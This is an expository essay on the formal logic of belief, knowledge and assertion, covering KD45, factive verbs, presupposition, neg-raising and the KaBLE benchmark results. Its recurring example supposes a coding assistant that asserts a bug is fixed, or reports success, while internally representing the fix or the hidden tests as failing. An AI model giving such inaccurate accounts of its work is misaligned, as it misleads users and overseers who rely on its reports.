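# Formal logic for what an AI system asserts and what it believes: factive verbs, conditional disbelief and embedded propositions

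## Asserting, believing and disbelieving: the basic notions and notation

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that studies knowledge and belief. The part that deals only with belief is called doxastic logic, from the Greek word for opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) credits Georg Henrik von Wright with starting the modern formal study in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) with the possible-worlds interpretation on which the field still rests. Economists and computer scientists later adopted these methods because they too have to describe both what an agent has information about and what is true. People now use the vocabulary that these logics formalise to talk about AI systems, saying that a system knows something, doesn't believe something, or said something it did not believe.

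A user asks a coding assistant, a language model that edits software on request, to repair a fault. The assistant writes "the bug is fixed", but its internal state represents that sentence as false. Let f stand for "the bug is fixed" and t for "the hidden tests pass", where the hidden tests are checks that the assistant cannot see. The actual condition of the code, what the assistant asserts and what it believes can differ, so the notation must distinguish them. "Belief" here means whatever internal state plays the role of belief in a model; philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether language models have such states.

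### Propositions, that-clauses and operators

In the report "the assistant believes that the bug is fixed", the that-clause is "that the bug is fixed". A proposition is what the that-clause contributes to the report, the thing believed, asserted or known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* lists four roles for propositions: bearers of truth and falsity, objects of belief, referents of that-clauses and meanings of sentences. It also cites David Lewis's suspicion that no single thing could fill all four. For now, only the role in reports matters.

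Believing, knowing, hoping and doubting are propositional attitudes, cognitive relations that someone bears to a proposition. A sentence can contain a that-clause without reporting an attitude. For example, "The barometer indicated that it is going to rain", from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Propositions*, has the same grammar as an attitude report but does not attribute a belief to the barometer.

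Logicians write B for "the agent believes that". B is an operator because putting it in front of a sentence produces another sentence. If p and q are sentences, so are ¬p ("not p"), p ∧ q ("p and q"), p → q ("if p, then q") and Bp. This allows sentences such as B¬f, ¬Bf, B(t → f) and BBf, where BBf means that the assistant believes that it believes that the bug is fixed. The operators K for "knows" and A for "asserts" have the same grammar, but Kp, unlike Bp, can be true only if p is true.

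Negation is also an operator, but it is truth-functional, meaning that the truth value of p determines the truth value of ¬p. Belief is not truth-functional. The truth value of one sentence can determine that of another in only four ways, so if B were truth-functional, every agent would believe all sentences, no sentences, exactly the true ones, or exactly the false ones. Real believers fit none of these patterns. For example, if the bug is fixed and the hidden tests pass, then f and t are both true, but the assistant may still believe t without believing f.

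The standard example in philosophy is Lois Lane, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* discusses at length. She accepts "Superman is strong" and rejects "Clark Kent is strong" because she doesn't know that the two names belong to one man. The two sentences have the same truth value, but most people would say that she believes the first and does not believe the second. On a common view of names, the two sentences also agree in every possible circumstance, so her case is a problem for the possible-worlds account of belief too.

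### Belief as truth in every open world

That account starts from the idea that believing something means excluding possibilities. A possible world is a complete way things could be. The worlds compatible with everything the agent believes remain open for it, and the agent believes p if p is true in all of them.

A model in the logician's sense makes this exact. It has three parts: a set of worlds, a specification of which basic sentences are true at which world, and an accessibility relation R. To write wRv is to say that v is open given what the agent believes at w. The clause for belief, as Caie, in *Doxastic Logic*, gives it, is then:

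Bp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world v such that wRv.

The running example needs only two worlds, and the hidden tests pass in both. The bug is fixed in w₁ but not in w₂, where the tests miss it. The assistant's internal state treats f as false, so w₂ is the only open world, whichever world is actual. R therefore contains only the pairs (w₁, w₂) and (w₂, w₂).

| World | f | t | Bf | B¬f | Bt |
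|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | true | true | false | true | true |
| w₂ | false | true | false | true | true |

The value of B¬f at w₁ depends on the worlds open from w₁. The only one is w₂, where ¬f is true, so B¬f is true at w₁. But the bug is fixed at w₁, so the assistant's belief is false there, although the same belief is correct at w₂. The top row also shows the failure of truth-functionality described above, since f and t are both true at w₁, but Bt is true and Bf is false.

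If R is changed so that both worlds are open from each, f is true in one open world and false in the other. Bf and B¬f then both fail, so the assistant has no view about the bug, though it still believes t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar model for knowledge, in which Zoe hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see, so she knows the hen is there. Since the dog never barks, she cannot tell a yard with a dog from one without, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

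### The axioms of KD45

Further principles about belief correspond to conditions on R. The usual package takes its name from the traditional labels of its four axioms.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | An agent that believes a conditional and its "if" part also believes the "then" part | none |
| D (consistency) | Bp → ¬B¬p | An agent that believes p does not also believe its negation | some world is open from every world |
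| 4 (positive introspection) | Bp → BBp | An agent that believes p believes that it does | if wRv and vRu, then wRu |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | An agent that lacks the belief that p believes that it lacks it | if wRv and wRu, then vRu |

The possible-worlds clause validates both K and the rule that the agent believes every logical truth, which together produce the problem of logical omniscience. The other three axioms are optional, though both versions of the two-world model satisfy them. The principle Bp → p is omitted because beliefs can be false. At w₁, for example, the agent believes ¬f although f is true.

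Together, the KD45 axioms imply that an agent makes no mistakes about its own beliefs and overlooks none of them. Suppose an agent does not believe p. By axiom 5 it believes ¬Bp, so by D it does not believe Bp. The contrapositive is BBp → Bp, which means that an agent that believes that it believes p does believe p. Axiom 4 gives the converse, Bp → BBp.

Hardly anyone thinks that people are like this. Caie thinks it is a mistake to ask which logic is the true logic of ideal believers, since KD45 codifies one idealisation, weaker systems codify others, and different purposes call for different ones. The axioms become contentious when someone claims that all possible believers satisfy them, or that rational believers ought to, and the introspection axioms are then the most open to objection. Hintikka accepted positive introspection (4) for belief, and Wolfgang Lenzen raised objections to it.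 Negative introspection (5) is more controversial, because it requires the agent to have a complete overview of its own information. That requirement may suit the tireless reasoners of game theory, but it is a poor default for a coding assistant. The assistant may have no internal state that bears on f, and nothing guarantees that it has a second state representing that absence. An argument about the assistant is therefore more secure if it needs only D than if it needs 4 or 5.

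### Disbelief, having no view and non-belief

"The assistant does not believe that the bug is fixed" can be read in two ways. If the negation falls inside the belief operator, B¬f, the assistant believes that the bug is not fixed. If it falls outside, ¬Bf, the assistant only lacks the belief that the bug is fixed. *Being of Two Minds* (Salmon 1995) treats disbelieving p as believing ¬p, failing to believe p as not believing p, and suspending judgment as believing neither p nor ¬p.

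| Bf | B¬f | The assistant's state |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | belief that the bug is fixed |
| false | true | disbelief |
| false | false | no view |
| true | true | contradictory beliefs, which D excludes |

Non-belief, ¬Bf, covers both disbelief and having no view. Given D, an assistant that believes ¬f does not believe f, so disbelief implies non-belief. The converse fails, as the second version of the two-world model shows. Someone who learns only that ¬Bf is true cannot tell whether the assistant believes the bug is still there or has no view either way.

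Salmon adds D as a separate postulate rather than building it into his definitions, and then argues against it using Saul Kripke's example of Pierre. Pierre believes that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and that the city he calls "London" is not, not realising they are the same city. On Salmon's reading, he both believes and disbelieves the single proposition that London is pretty, though he makes no logical error. If he also learns Italian and has no opinion on whether "Londra" is pretty, he suspends judgment on that proposition as well. To handle such cases, Salmon uses a three-place relation between a believer, a proposition and a way of taking the proposition. To believe p is to stand in this relation to p under at least one way of taking it, and the ban on contradiction applies only within a single way. A coding assistant could be in Pierre's position if it tracked one bug under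 both a ticket number and an error message without connecting the two. The running example assumes this has not happened, so D can stay.

A different objection concerns the definition of disbelief itself. In *Disbelief Is a Distinct Doxastic Attitude*, Smart argues that rejecting p is a different attitude from believing ¬p. His main case is Alfred, who grows up in a community that never mentions gods. Alfred hears a preacher and becomes a theist, then an agnostic, and finally an atheist. If belief and suspension are the only attitudes towards a proposition, then Alfred the atheist has no attitude towards the proposition that God exists, since he neither believes it nor suspends judgment on it. He would then have the same lack of attitude as before he heard the preacher, which Smart finds absurd.

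The formulas can still separate innocence from atheism, whatever we call the attitude. With g for "God exists", B¬g is false of Alfred in his childhood and true of him at the end. But they cannot separate innocence from agnosticism, because ¬Bg ∧ ¬B¬g is true in both periods. Salmon acknowledges this difference, noting that genuine suspension of judgment plausibly requires at least a grasp of the proposition. "No view" therefore covers both an assistant that has weighed whether the bug is fixed and remains undecided and one that never considered the question. A logic would need a further operator to distinguish them.

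Pruss (2025) asks whether Alice, who believes p, thereby disbelieves not-p, or whether she would have to believe not-not-p to do so. Smart points out that young children can presumably reject a negated sentence before they understand double negation. The puzzle disappears in possible-worlds models because p and ¬¬p are true at the same worlds, so an agent that believes one believes the other. This is convenient, but it also shows how coarse the models are. Logicians can instead give disbelief its own symbol, as Chopra, Heidema and Meyer do in *Some logics of belief and disbelief*, partly to obtain a negation weaker than the classical one. B¬f is enough for an assistant whose internal state represents f as false.

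### Assertion as a record of what was said

The operator A records what the assistant asserts. Af is true if the assistant asserted that the bug is fixed, and it implies nothing about why the assistant did so or whether it was sincere. The running example can now be written as Af ∧ B¬f, and no axiom of KD45 conflicts with this formula.

None of the axioms for B carries over to A. An assistant can write "the bug is fixed" at the top of a summary and "the bug is not fixed" further down, in which case Af and A¬f are both true. It can also assert t and t → f without asserting f. As with B, the position of the negation matters, because ¬Af is true of an assistant that said nothing about whether the bug is fixed, while A¬f requires a denial.

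Inferring Bf from Af requires extra premises. The best-known one is Kripke's disquotation principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly formulates it, an agent that sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what the sentence expresses. These conditions matter because an insincere speaker can utter the sentence without believing it, and an incompetent one may have misunderstood the words. Af alone does not establish sincerity or competence, so Bf does not follow from it.

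Even a sincere assertion may not show that the speaker believes what they say. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they were not. It calls these in-between cases of believing, in which it is not quite right either to ascribe the belief or to deny it. The operator B cannot represent such cases as in-between, because Bp is either true or false at any given world. Anyone who formalises one therefore has to decide first whether the words or the dispositions count as the belief.

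## Factive verbs: reports that vouch for the truth of what is believed

The assistant can believe that the bug is fixed even if the repair failed, but it can know this only if the repair worked. Someone who reports "the assistant knows that the bug is fixed" is therefore making a claim about the code as well as the assistant, and would have to withdraw the report if they found the bug was still there.

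### Entailment and presupposition

"Know" is the standard example of a factive verb, but Sander (2025), in *A Puzzle About Anti-Factives*, points out that scholars use the word "factive" in two ways. Philosophers often mean an entailment. For Timothy Williamson, an attitude is factive if p follows deductively from the report that someone has that attitude towards p. For knowledge, this is the principle Kp → p. Many linguists instead require the report to presuppose p, which means that it takes p for granted and usually still does when it is negated or turned into a question.

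Linguists test for a presupposition by embedding the report in sentences that would cancel an ordinary entailment and checking whether a hearer would still infer that the that-clause is true. The table applies this test to four reports about the assistant, where f is again "the bug is fixed".

| Report | Plain statement | Negated | As a question | Inside "if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knows that f | f follows | f taken for granted | f taken for granted | f usually taken for granted |
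| realises that f | f follows | f taken for granted | f taken for granted | f often taken for granted |
| is right that f | f follows | f denied | f left open | f left open |
| believes that f | f left open | f left open | f left open | f left open |

"Is right that" entails f without presupposing it. If a colleague says "the assistant isn't right that the bug is fixed", we infer that the bug is still there. The colleague takes for granted that the assistant thinks it is fixed. "Know" also requires both a belief and its truth, but it presupposes the truth. "The assistant doesn't know that the bug is fixed" takes for granted that the bug is fixed and denies that the assistant knows it.

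The presupposition of a factive verb can also disappear. Sander cites a newspaper sentence about what would follow if detectives discover that earlier investigators ignored evidence. Although "discover" is factive, the sentence leaves open whether the earlier investigators ignored any evidence, but it still presupposes that there was a shooting to investigate. Linguists therefore distinguish hard triggers, such as "the shooting", whose presuppositions are difficult to remove, from soft triggers, such as "discover" and "know". The verb's subject also matters, since "John doesn't know that Bill came" presupposes that Bill came, but "I don't know that Bill came" does not.

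### What the operator K leaves out

The possible-worlds clause for K is the same as the clause for B, except that it covers the worlds that the agent's knowledge leaves open. The relation for K must also be reflexive, which means that every world is open from itself. The actual world is therefore always open, so whatever the agent knows is true. Logicians call the resulting axiom, Kp → p, T.

In *Naïve epistemics*, Bio and Khemlani give an example that combines this axiom with the closure principle K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq). Olga knows that if there is an ace in the deck, there is a queen, and she knows there is an ace. Closure implies that she knows there is a queen, and T then implies that there is one. If Olga merely believed both premises, we could conclude that she believes there is a queen, but we could conclude nothing about the deck.

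Axiom T gives only the entailment from Kp to p. Its contrapositive is ¬p → ¬Kp, so ¬Kf is true whenever the bug is not fixed, and ¬Kf ∧ ¬f is consistent. But a reader who sees "the assistant doesn't know that the bug is fixed" in a project log will normally conclude that the bug is fixed and that the assistant has missed it.

We could translate the engineer's sentence by hand as f ∧ ¬Kf. For "if the assistant knows that the bug is fixed, it will close the ticket", we could write f ∧ (Kf → c), with c for "the assistant will close the ticket". These formulas have the right truth conditions, but each formula puts an f outside the negation or the "if", while the English that-clause is inside it. A general translation method has to explain this difference.

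### A repair with partial truth values

One method allows some sentences to lack a truth value. Let K* be a version of "knows" that yields a true or false sentence only when the embedded proposition is true.

| f | Kf | K*f | ¬K*f |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | false | undefined | undefined |

Negation swaps "true" and "false" and leaves "undefined" unchanged, so K*f and ¬K*f both have a truth value only if f is true. By definition, a sentence presupposes p if it is true or false only when p is true. This definition also covers questions, since "does the assistant know that the bug is fixed?" has a true answer, yes or no, only if f is true.

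Conditionals need a rule that works from left to right. If the "if" part is undefined, the whole conditional is undefined. If the "if" part is false, the conditional is true regardless of the "then" part. On this rule K*f → c is undefined when f is false, so "if the assistant knows that the bug is fixed, it will close the ticket" presupposes that the bug is fixed. But f → K*f always has a truth value, because it is true when f is false, and K*f is defined when f is true. This matches English, where "if the bug is fixed, the assistant knows that it is" presupposes nothing about whether the bug is fixed.

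The detectives example is still a problem, because the rule wrongly predicts that the newspaper sentence presupposes that the investigators ignored evidence. The usual remedy is to add an operator that turns "undefined" into "false" and changes nothing else. If we apply it to K*f, the result is true exactly when Kf is true. Ordinary K is therefore K* with its presupposition cancelled, and ¬Kf corresponds to the remark "it's not true that the assistant knows the bug is fixed, because it isn't fixed". With this operator we can represent both readings, but we can't determine which one a speaker intends.

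### Knowing as a relation to a proof

Tanaka, Mineshima and Bekki (2017), in *Factivity and presupposition in Dependent Type Semantics*, instead make the presupposition one of the conditions for a formula to be well-formed. They work in dependent type theory, where a proposition is a type and the objects of that type are its proofs. The notation x : f means that x is a proof of f, and a proposition is true if it has a proof. Other formulas can refer to these proofs, so a verb can take a proof as an argument.

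"Know" is such a verb in their analysis, and "believe" is not. The philosopher David Corfield reached a similar idea in an online discussion, where Corfield (2017) wrote out the difference. In a simplified notation, with a for the assistant, it is:

- believe(a, f) is a proposition as soon as f is a proposition.
- know(a, f, x) is a proposition only if x is a proof of f.

Negation applies only to propositions, so we need a proof of f to write ¬know(a, f, x), just as we do for the positive report. Corfield takes a general definition from the logician Aarne Ranta, in which B presupposes A if B is a well-formed proposition only given a proof of A, and A entails B if a proof of A yields a proof of B.

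The theory also needs an account of where the proof comes from. Tanaka and colleagues illustrate this with "the book arrived". The word "the" contributes a placeholder for a pair made up of a thing and a proof that it is a book. Checking that the sentence is well formed starts a search for such a pair in the background knowledge and the preceding discourse. An "if" clause can supply the pair, as when "if John ordered a book" is followed by a mention of "the book". The same mechanism handles "if the bug is fixed, the assistant knows that it is", which we can write as (x : f) → know(a, f, x). The "if" part introduces a hypothetical proof x of f, and the "then" part uses it.

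Japanese offers some support for giving the two verbs different objects. Tanaka and colleagues observe that "sitteiru" (know) takes a clause marked with "koto", while "sinziteiru" (believe) takes one marked with "to", and that "koto" clauses generally trigger the factive presupposition while "to" clauses do not. One drawback of the analysis, which Corfield notes, is that "knows" does not lead to "believes" without an addition, either making belief a component of the definition of knowledge or adding a function that turns proofs of the first report into proofs of the second. Another is that a proof of f is less clearly defined for a piece of software than for a theorem, since software can pass its tests and still have a bug. K* needs only the truth of f, so it is easier to apply to the assistant.

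### Can belief and truth define knowledge?

Defining Kp as p ∧ Bp, or true belief, would make K factive, but it would also count lucky guesses as knowledge. In w₂ of the previous section's two-world model, the repair failed and ¬f ∧ B¬f holds. But the assistant would have believed ¬f even if the repair had worked, so it is right by luck, and few people would say that it knows ¬f.

One philosophical tradition adds a third condition, that the agent must have a justification for the belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier gave counterexamples in which a justified belief is true by luck. Some philosophers have concluded that knowledge cannot be defined as belief plus other conditions. Robert Stalnaker instead defined belief in terms of knowledge. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* sets out his system, in which knowledge obeys the closure principle, the agent knows every logical truth,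 and the following axioms hold.

| Label | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| T | Kp → p | What the agent knows is true |
| 4 | Kp → KKp | An agent that knows p knows that it does |
| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | The agent has no contradictory beliefs |
| KB | Kp → Bp | An agent that knows p believes it |
| PI | Bp → KBp | An agent that believes p knows that it does |
| NI | ¬Bp → K¬Bp | An agent that lacks the belief that p knows that it lacks it |
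| SB | Bp → BKp | An agent that believes p believes that it knows p |

These axioms imply that Bp is equivalent to ¬K¬Kp, so an agent believes p exactly when it does not know that it does not know p.

For the first direction, suppose Bp. By SB the agent believes Kp, so by D it does not believe ¬Kp. By KB an agent knows only what it believes, so it does not know ¬Kp, which is ¬K¬Kp. For the other direction, suppose ¬Bp. By NI the agent knows ¬Bp. By KB, ¬Bp implies ¬Kp, and since knowledge is closed under logical consequence, the agent knows ¬Kp. So ¬Bp implies K¬Kp, and therefore ¬K¬Kp implies Bp.

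The resulting belief operator obeys exactly the KD45 axioms. A three-world model from the same paper, applied below to the bug, shows that a belief can be true without being knowledge.

| World | f | Worlds that knowledge leaves open | Kf | Bf, defined as ¬K¬Kf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | true | u₁, u₂, u₃ | false | true |
| u₂ | false | u₂, u₃ | false | true |
| u₃ | true | u₃ | true | true |

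Bf is true at every world because u₃ is open from each of them, and the assistant knows f at u₃. The belief is knowledge at u₃ and false at u₂. At u₁ it is true but is not knowledge, because what the assistant knows there does not exclude u₂. The belief is the same in all three worlds, so an observer could not tell which world is actual by inspecting the belief alone.

The axioms allow an agent whose true beliefs are all knowledge. If we take any KD45 belief operator B and define Kp as p ∧ Bp, every axiom in the table holds. Stalnaker's system therefore permits a difference between true belief and knowledge but does not specify what more knowledge requires.

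The most disputed assumption in Stalnaker's system is SB. Suppose the assistant believes that the bug is fixed but recognises that it hasn't run enough tests to know. Then Bf and B¬Kf are both true. By SB, BKf is also true, so the assistant has contradictory beliefs, which D forbids. The system therefore rules out this state, although it is common in people. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* describes belief in Stalnaker's sense as very strong, close to being convinced. PI and NI also require the agent to know, for every proposition, whether it believes it, which is more than the introspection axioms of KD45 require. PI follows from the other axioms.

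Axiom 4 for knowledge is also controversial. Williamson argues that it leads to paradox if knowledge requires a margin of error. Without 4, it matters whether we axiomatize belief or define it in terms of knowledge. If we drop 4 and keep Stalnaker's other axioms, belief still obeys KD45. If we instead define Bp as ¬K¬Kp and keep only T, closure and the condition that D imposes on knowledge, an agent can believe p and believe q without believing p ∧ q. This happens when the agent knows p in one world open from its actual world and q in another, but doesn't know both in any open world. For the coding assistant, it is safer to keep B and K as separate operators joined by T and KB, and to add further links only when an argument requires them.

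### Verbs for false belief

In logic, a false belief (Bp ∧ ¬p) is as easy to write as a true one (Bp ∧ p). English has many factive verbs, yet it seems to have no verb that reports a belief and requires it to be false. Richard Holton called such verbs contrafactive and invented "wrongthink" as an example. A speaker who said "the assistant wrongthinks that the bug is fixed" would attribute the belief to the assistant and reject it with one verb.

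The gap is puzzling because we often report false beliefs. Sander borrows Daniel Dennett's example of children at a Punch and Judy show who squeal as Punch prepares to throw a box over a cliff. They saw Judy climb out of the box, and they know that Punch thinks she is still inside. Verbs that suggest falsity even seem to help with such cases, since Chinese children do better on false-belief tasks when the experimenter uses one instead of a neutral verb.

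Holton's explanation is that belief relates a person to a proposition, while knowledge relates a person to a fact. A contrafactive verb would then have to relate a person to an "anti-fact", and he holds that there are no such things. Sander replies that a contrafactive verb needs no anti-facts, because it can report an ordinary belief and add that its content is false, as Bp ∧ ¬p does. Dependent type theory also allows such a verb, which could take a proof of ¬p as an argument just as "know" takes a proof of p.

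Sander also disputes that the gap is complete. The German verb "wähnen", as Gottlob Frege used it in 1892, seems to be contrafactive. In Frege's example, the politician August Bebel "wähnt" that returning Alsace-Lorraine would appease France's desire for revenge. Frege reads the sentence as expressing two thoughts, that Bebel believes this and that it is false. Holton suspects that Frege mistook a suggestion for part of the meaning. But a 1905 dictionary entry glosses one use of the verb as "wrongly assume", and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap later endorsed Frege's reading. German speakers today disagree about whether "A wähnt that p, but p" is a contradiction.

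Phrases such as "is under the illusion that" also report a belief as false, if we don't insist on a single unanalysable verb. This phrase even seems to presuppose that the belief is false, since "the assistant isn't under the illusion that the bug is fixed" still implies that the bug is there. The Spanish contrafactive "creerse", a reflexive verb, behaves differently. "Juan se cree que está lloviendo" implies that Juan believes it is raining when it is not, but the negated sentence conveys that it is raining. The formula Bp ∧ ¬p matches only the positive sentence, because the formula's negation, ¬Bp ∨ p, doesn't settle whether it is raining.

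The remaining question is why contrafactives are rarer than factives. One proposal is that plain "believe" already implies falsity, since a speaker who thought the belief true would have said "know". But "the doctor believes that the patient will not recover" does not imply that the patient will recover. Sander's conjecture appeals to the principle of charity, the idea that we can make sense of other people only if we assume that most of what they believe is true. If we trust others by default, verbs for endorsing a belief will be useful more often than verbs for rejecting one. This is plausible, but it predicts only a difference in frequency, so finding a few more contrafactive verbs would neither confirm nor refute it.

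### Is "know" factive at all?

Allan Hazlett denies that "know" is factive. People say that everyone knew that stress caused ulcers until two Australian doctors proved in the early 1980s that bacteria cause them. The sentence sounds fine, although nobody thinks the cause of ulcers changed. If "know" entailed the truth of its that-clause, the sentence would contradict itself.

Defenders of factivity say that the speaker isn't using "know" literally. On one account, the word is in implied quotation marks and means something like "felt sure". On another, which Holton calls protagonist projection, the speaker reports the state of the people described as they would have reported it themselves. In Stalnaker's notation, a natural formula for this second reading is BKp, the belief that one knows p, which is compatible with ¬p.

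Sander thinks experiments have made such answers harder to rely on. Judith Degen and Judith Tonhauser showed roughly 350 participants sentences such as "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake, but he didn't", and asked whether the speaker had contradicted himself. Almost everyone said yes for "be right", about 80% did for "know", and between 40% and 80% did for "reveal", "inform" and "admit". In another study, of nine European languages, participants rated replies of the form "Bill knows that she went to the movies, but Susan realised that she is at home". On average, 38% of the ratings were "completely acceptable" and 31% were "completely unacceptable", with the rest in between.

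Sander concludes that factivity comes in degrees, with some verbs committing the speaker more strongly than others to the truth of the that-clause. The data also fit a less radical view. Some participants wrongly called even the "think" sentences contradictory, so some of the disagreement about "know" may be noise. Other participants may have adopted Melissa's point of view, as protagonist projection would predict.

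Hazlett's examples count against translating every English "knows" as K, but not against axiom T, which is a stipulation about K. Someone who formalises a report has to check whether the speaker is endorsing the that-clause or only describing how things seemed to the people in the report.

### Reporting what a model knows

The verb a writer uses to describe an AI system determines what the writer has to check. "The model knows that the bug is fixed" commits the writer to f, that the bug is fixed, while "the model believes that the bug is fixed" can be supported by evidence about the model alone. Suppose the assistant reports success while its internal state represents the hidden tests as failing. If t is "the hidden tests pass", this evidence supports B¬t, that the assistant believes the tests don't pass. To write "it knew that the tests failed", K¬t, the writer must also run the tests and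 have some reason to think that the assistant wasn't right by accident.

Negative reports need the same care. "The model didn't know that the tests failed" normally presupposes that they did fail, even though it sounds like a modest claim. A speaker can therefore mislead by presupposing something false without asserting it. If the reporter hasn't run the tests, "the model didn't believe that the tests failed" is safer.

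Belief reports can still lead readers to think that the belief is true. Sander notes that "Sam believes that this is an Aztec potsherd" may convey that it is one, if Sam is known to be an expert. Likewise, a reader who trusts the assistant's judgment may take "the assistant believes that the bug is fixed" as good evidence that it is fixed. That inference rests on the reader's trust in the assistant, since the reporter has not vouched for the fix. When the state of the code matters, the reporter can state it separately, as f ∧ Bf or ¬f ∧ Bf.

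### Language models on "know" and "believe"

Language models also have to interpret these verbs when users write them. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this ability called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation). According to *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025), the team started with 1,000 sentences from ten subject areas, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half were true statements that the team had checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half were versions with a detail changed to make them false. The team used these sentences in thirteen tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions. In some questions, the model had to verify a statement. In others, it had to confirm that a speaker held a belief or deal with nested claims such as "James knows that Mary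 knows that p".

The belief questions are logically easy. If a user says "I believe that p" and asks whether they believe that p, the answer is yes, whether or not p is true. According to the public leaderboard for *Belief in the Machine*, the models in the 2024 study scored 54.4% when the speaker was "I" and 80.7% when the speaker was a third person.

The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 3 November 2025 and covered 24 models. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives separate averages for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and for GPT-4o and later models.

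| Measure (published November 2025) | Models before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when a first-person belief is false rather than true | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when a third-person belief is false rather than true | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Accuracy varied widely across models. Dolan reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true first-person beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. On false beliefs, the newer models averaged 95% in the third person and 62.6% in the first. Developers have since replaced these models, which were released up to early 2025, with much more capable ones, so the scores don't show how current models would do.

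A model that answers no because p is false is treating "believe" as factive, which amounts to accepting Bp → p for the user. But the newer models almost never did this for James or Mary, and "I believe that p" has the same logical form as "Mary believes that p". So they could evidently separate belief from truth, and the speaker's role in the conversation seems to better explain the first-person failures. Models learn to correct users' mistakes, and according to the press release, they often corrected the fact when they should have acknowledged the belief. Adding "really" to the question, as in "do I really believe", lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. A human listener might also hear that question as an invitation to doubt.

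The errors with "know" are different. When a user claimed to know something false, the models rarely pointed out that nobody can know a falsehood. Instead, they either tried to verify the statement or rejected it without mentioning the verb. Questions about nested knowledge need only two applications of axiom T. If James knows that Mary knows that p, then Mary knows that p, and so p is true. Some models, including Gemini 2 Flash, did well on these questions, but even correct answers sometimes came with inconsistent explanations. Some explanations relied on the fact that knowledge implies truth, while others dismissed what James and Mary know as irrelevant. KaBLE uses the strict sense of "know" expressed by axiom T, which about a fifth of the people in Degen and Tonhauser's experiment did not apply to Melissa and the cupcake.

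## Conditional disbelief: the readings of "if" with "not believe"

A reviewer reads the coding assistant's repair before anyone has run the hidden tests. She distrusts the tests, and might say either "If the tests pass, I don't believe the bug is fixed" or "I don't believe that if the tests pass, the bug is fixed". Both sentences contain "if", "not" and "believe", but English grammar does not settle how the three combine, and there are at least six candidate formulas. B now stands for the reviewer's beliefs.

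| Formula | Place of the condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| t → ¬Bf | outside the belief | If the tests pass, she lacks the belief that the bug is fixed |
| t → B¬f | outside the belief | If the tests pass, she believes that the bug is not fixed |
| ¬B(t → f) | inside what she believes | She lacks the belief that if the tests pass, the bug is fixed |
| B¬(t → f) | inside what she believes | She believes it is false that if the tests pass, the bug is fixed |
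| ¬B(f ∣ t) | a supposition | Supposing that the tests pass, she lacks the belief that the bug is fixed |
| B(¬f ∣ t) | a supposition | Supposing that the tests pass, she believes that the bug is not fixed |

The first two formulas link the actual test results to the reviewer's actual state of mind. Some English sentences do the same. If she closes a ticket whenever she believes that its bug is fixed, she can say of an old ticket "if it's still open, I don't believe the bug is fixed", using the ticket as evidence of her own opinion. The hidden tests give her no such evidence, because her present state of mind is the same whether they pass or fail. So t → ¬Bf can be true merely because the tests fail, even if she is convinced that the bug is fixed.

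### Neg-raising

The six formulas fall into three pairs. In each pair, one formula has the negation outside the belief and the other has it inside. The symbols make the difference between non-belief and disbelief clear, but English speakers regularly use the weaker form, non-belief, to convey disbelief. Someone who says "I don't believe it will rain" usually means that they believe it will stay dry. Linguists call this neg-raising, because the "not" seems to have moved up from the that-clause into the main clause. "Think", "want" and "expect" work the same way. "Know" and "be certain" do not, since "I'm not certain that it will rain" does not convey certainty that it won't.

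Grammar supports the idea that the negation belongs to the lower clause. "She won't arrive until Friday" must be negative, because "she will arrive until Friday" is ungrammatical. "I don't think she'll arrive until Friday" is also fine, even though the "not" comes before "think". But "I'm not certain she'll arrive until Friday" cannot mean that she will arrive on Friday and no earlier.

A common explanation of neg-raising is that speakers assume the person has a view, Bp ∨ B¬p. This assumption and ¬Bp together imply B¬p. The speaker can cancel the assumption, as in "I don't believe the bug is fixed, and I don't believe it isn't, because I haven't looked". Neg-raising therefore adds the reading B¬f without ruling out ¬Bf. For conditional belief, the corresponding assumption is B(f | t) ∨ B(¬f | t), which lets a hearer infer B(¬f | t) from ¬B(f | t).

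In the reviewer's second sentence, the negation can also move past the "if". Many hearers will take "I don't believe that if the tests pass, the bug is fixed" to mean that she believes that if the tests pass, the bug is *not* fixed. With the material conditional this is B(t → ¬f), a very different claim from B¬(t → f).

### Why the material conditional fails

The formula t → f is false only when t is true and f is false, so ¬(t → f) is equivalent to t ∧ ¬f. In possible-worlds models, anyone who believes a sentence also believes every equivalent sentence, so B¬(t → f) is equivalent to B(t ∧ ¬f), which implies Bt. To disbelieve the conditional, the reviewer would have to believe that the tests pass, but she may have no view about that or may expect them to fail.

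If she does expect the tests to fail, the weaker formula ¬B(t → f) doesn't describe her view either. When t is false in every open world, t → f is true in all of them, so she believes it even if she thinks little of the tests. She believes t → ¬f for the same reason.

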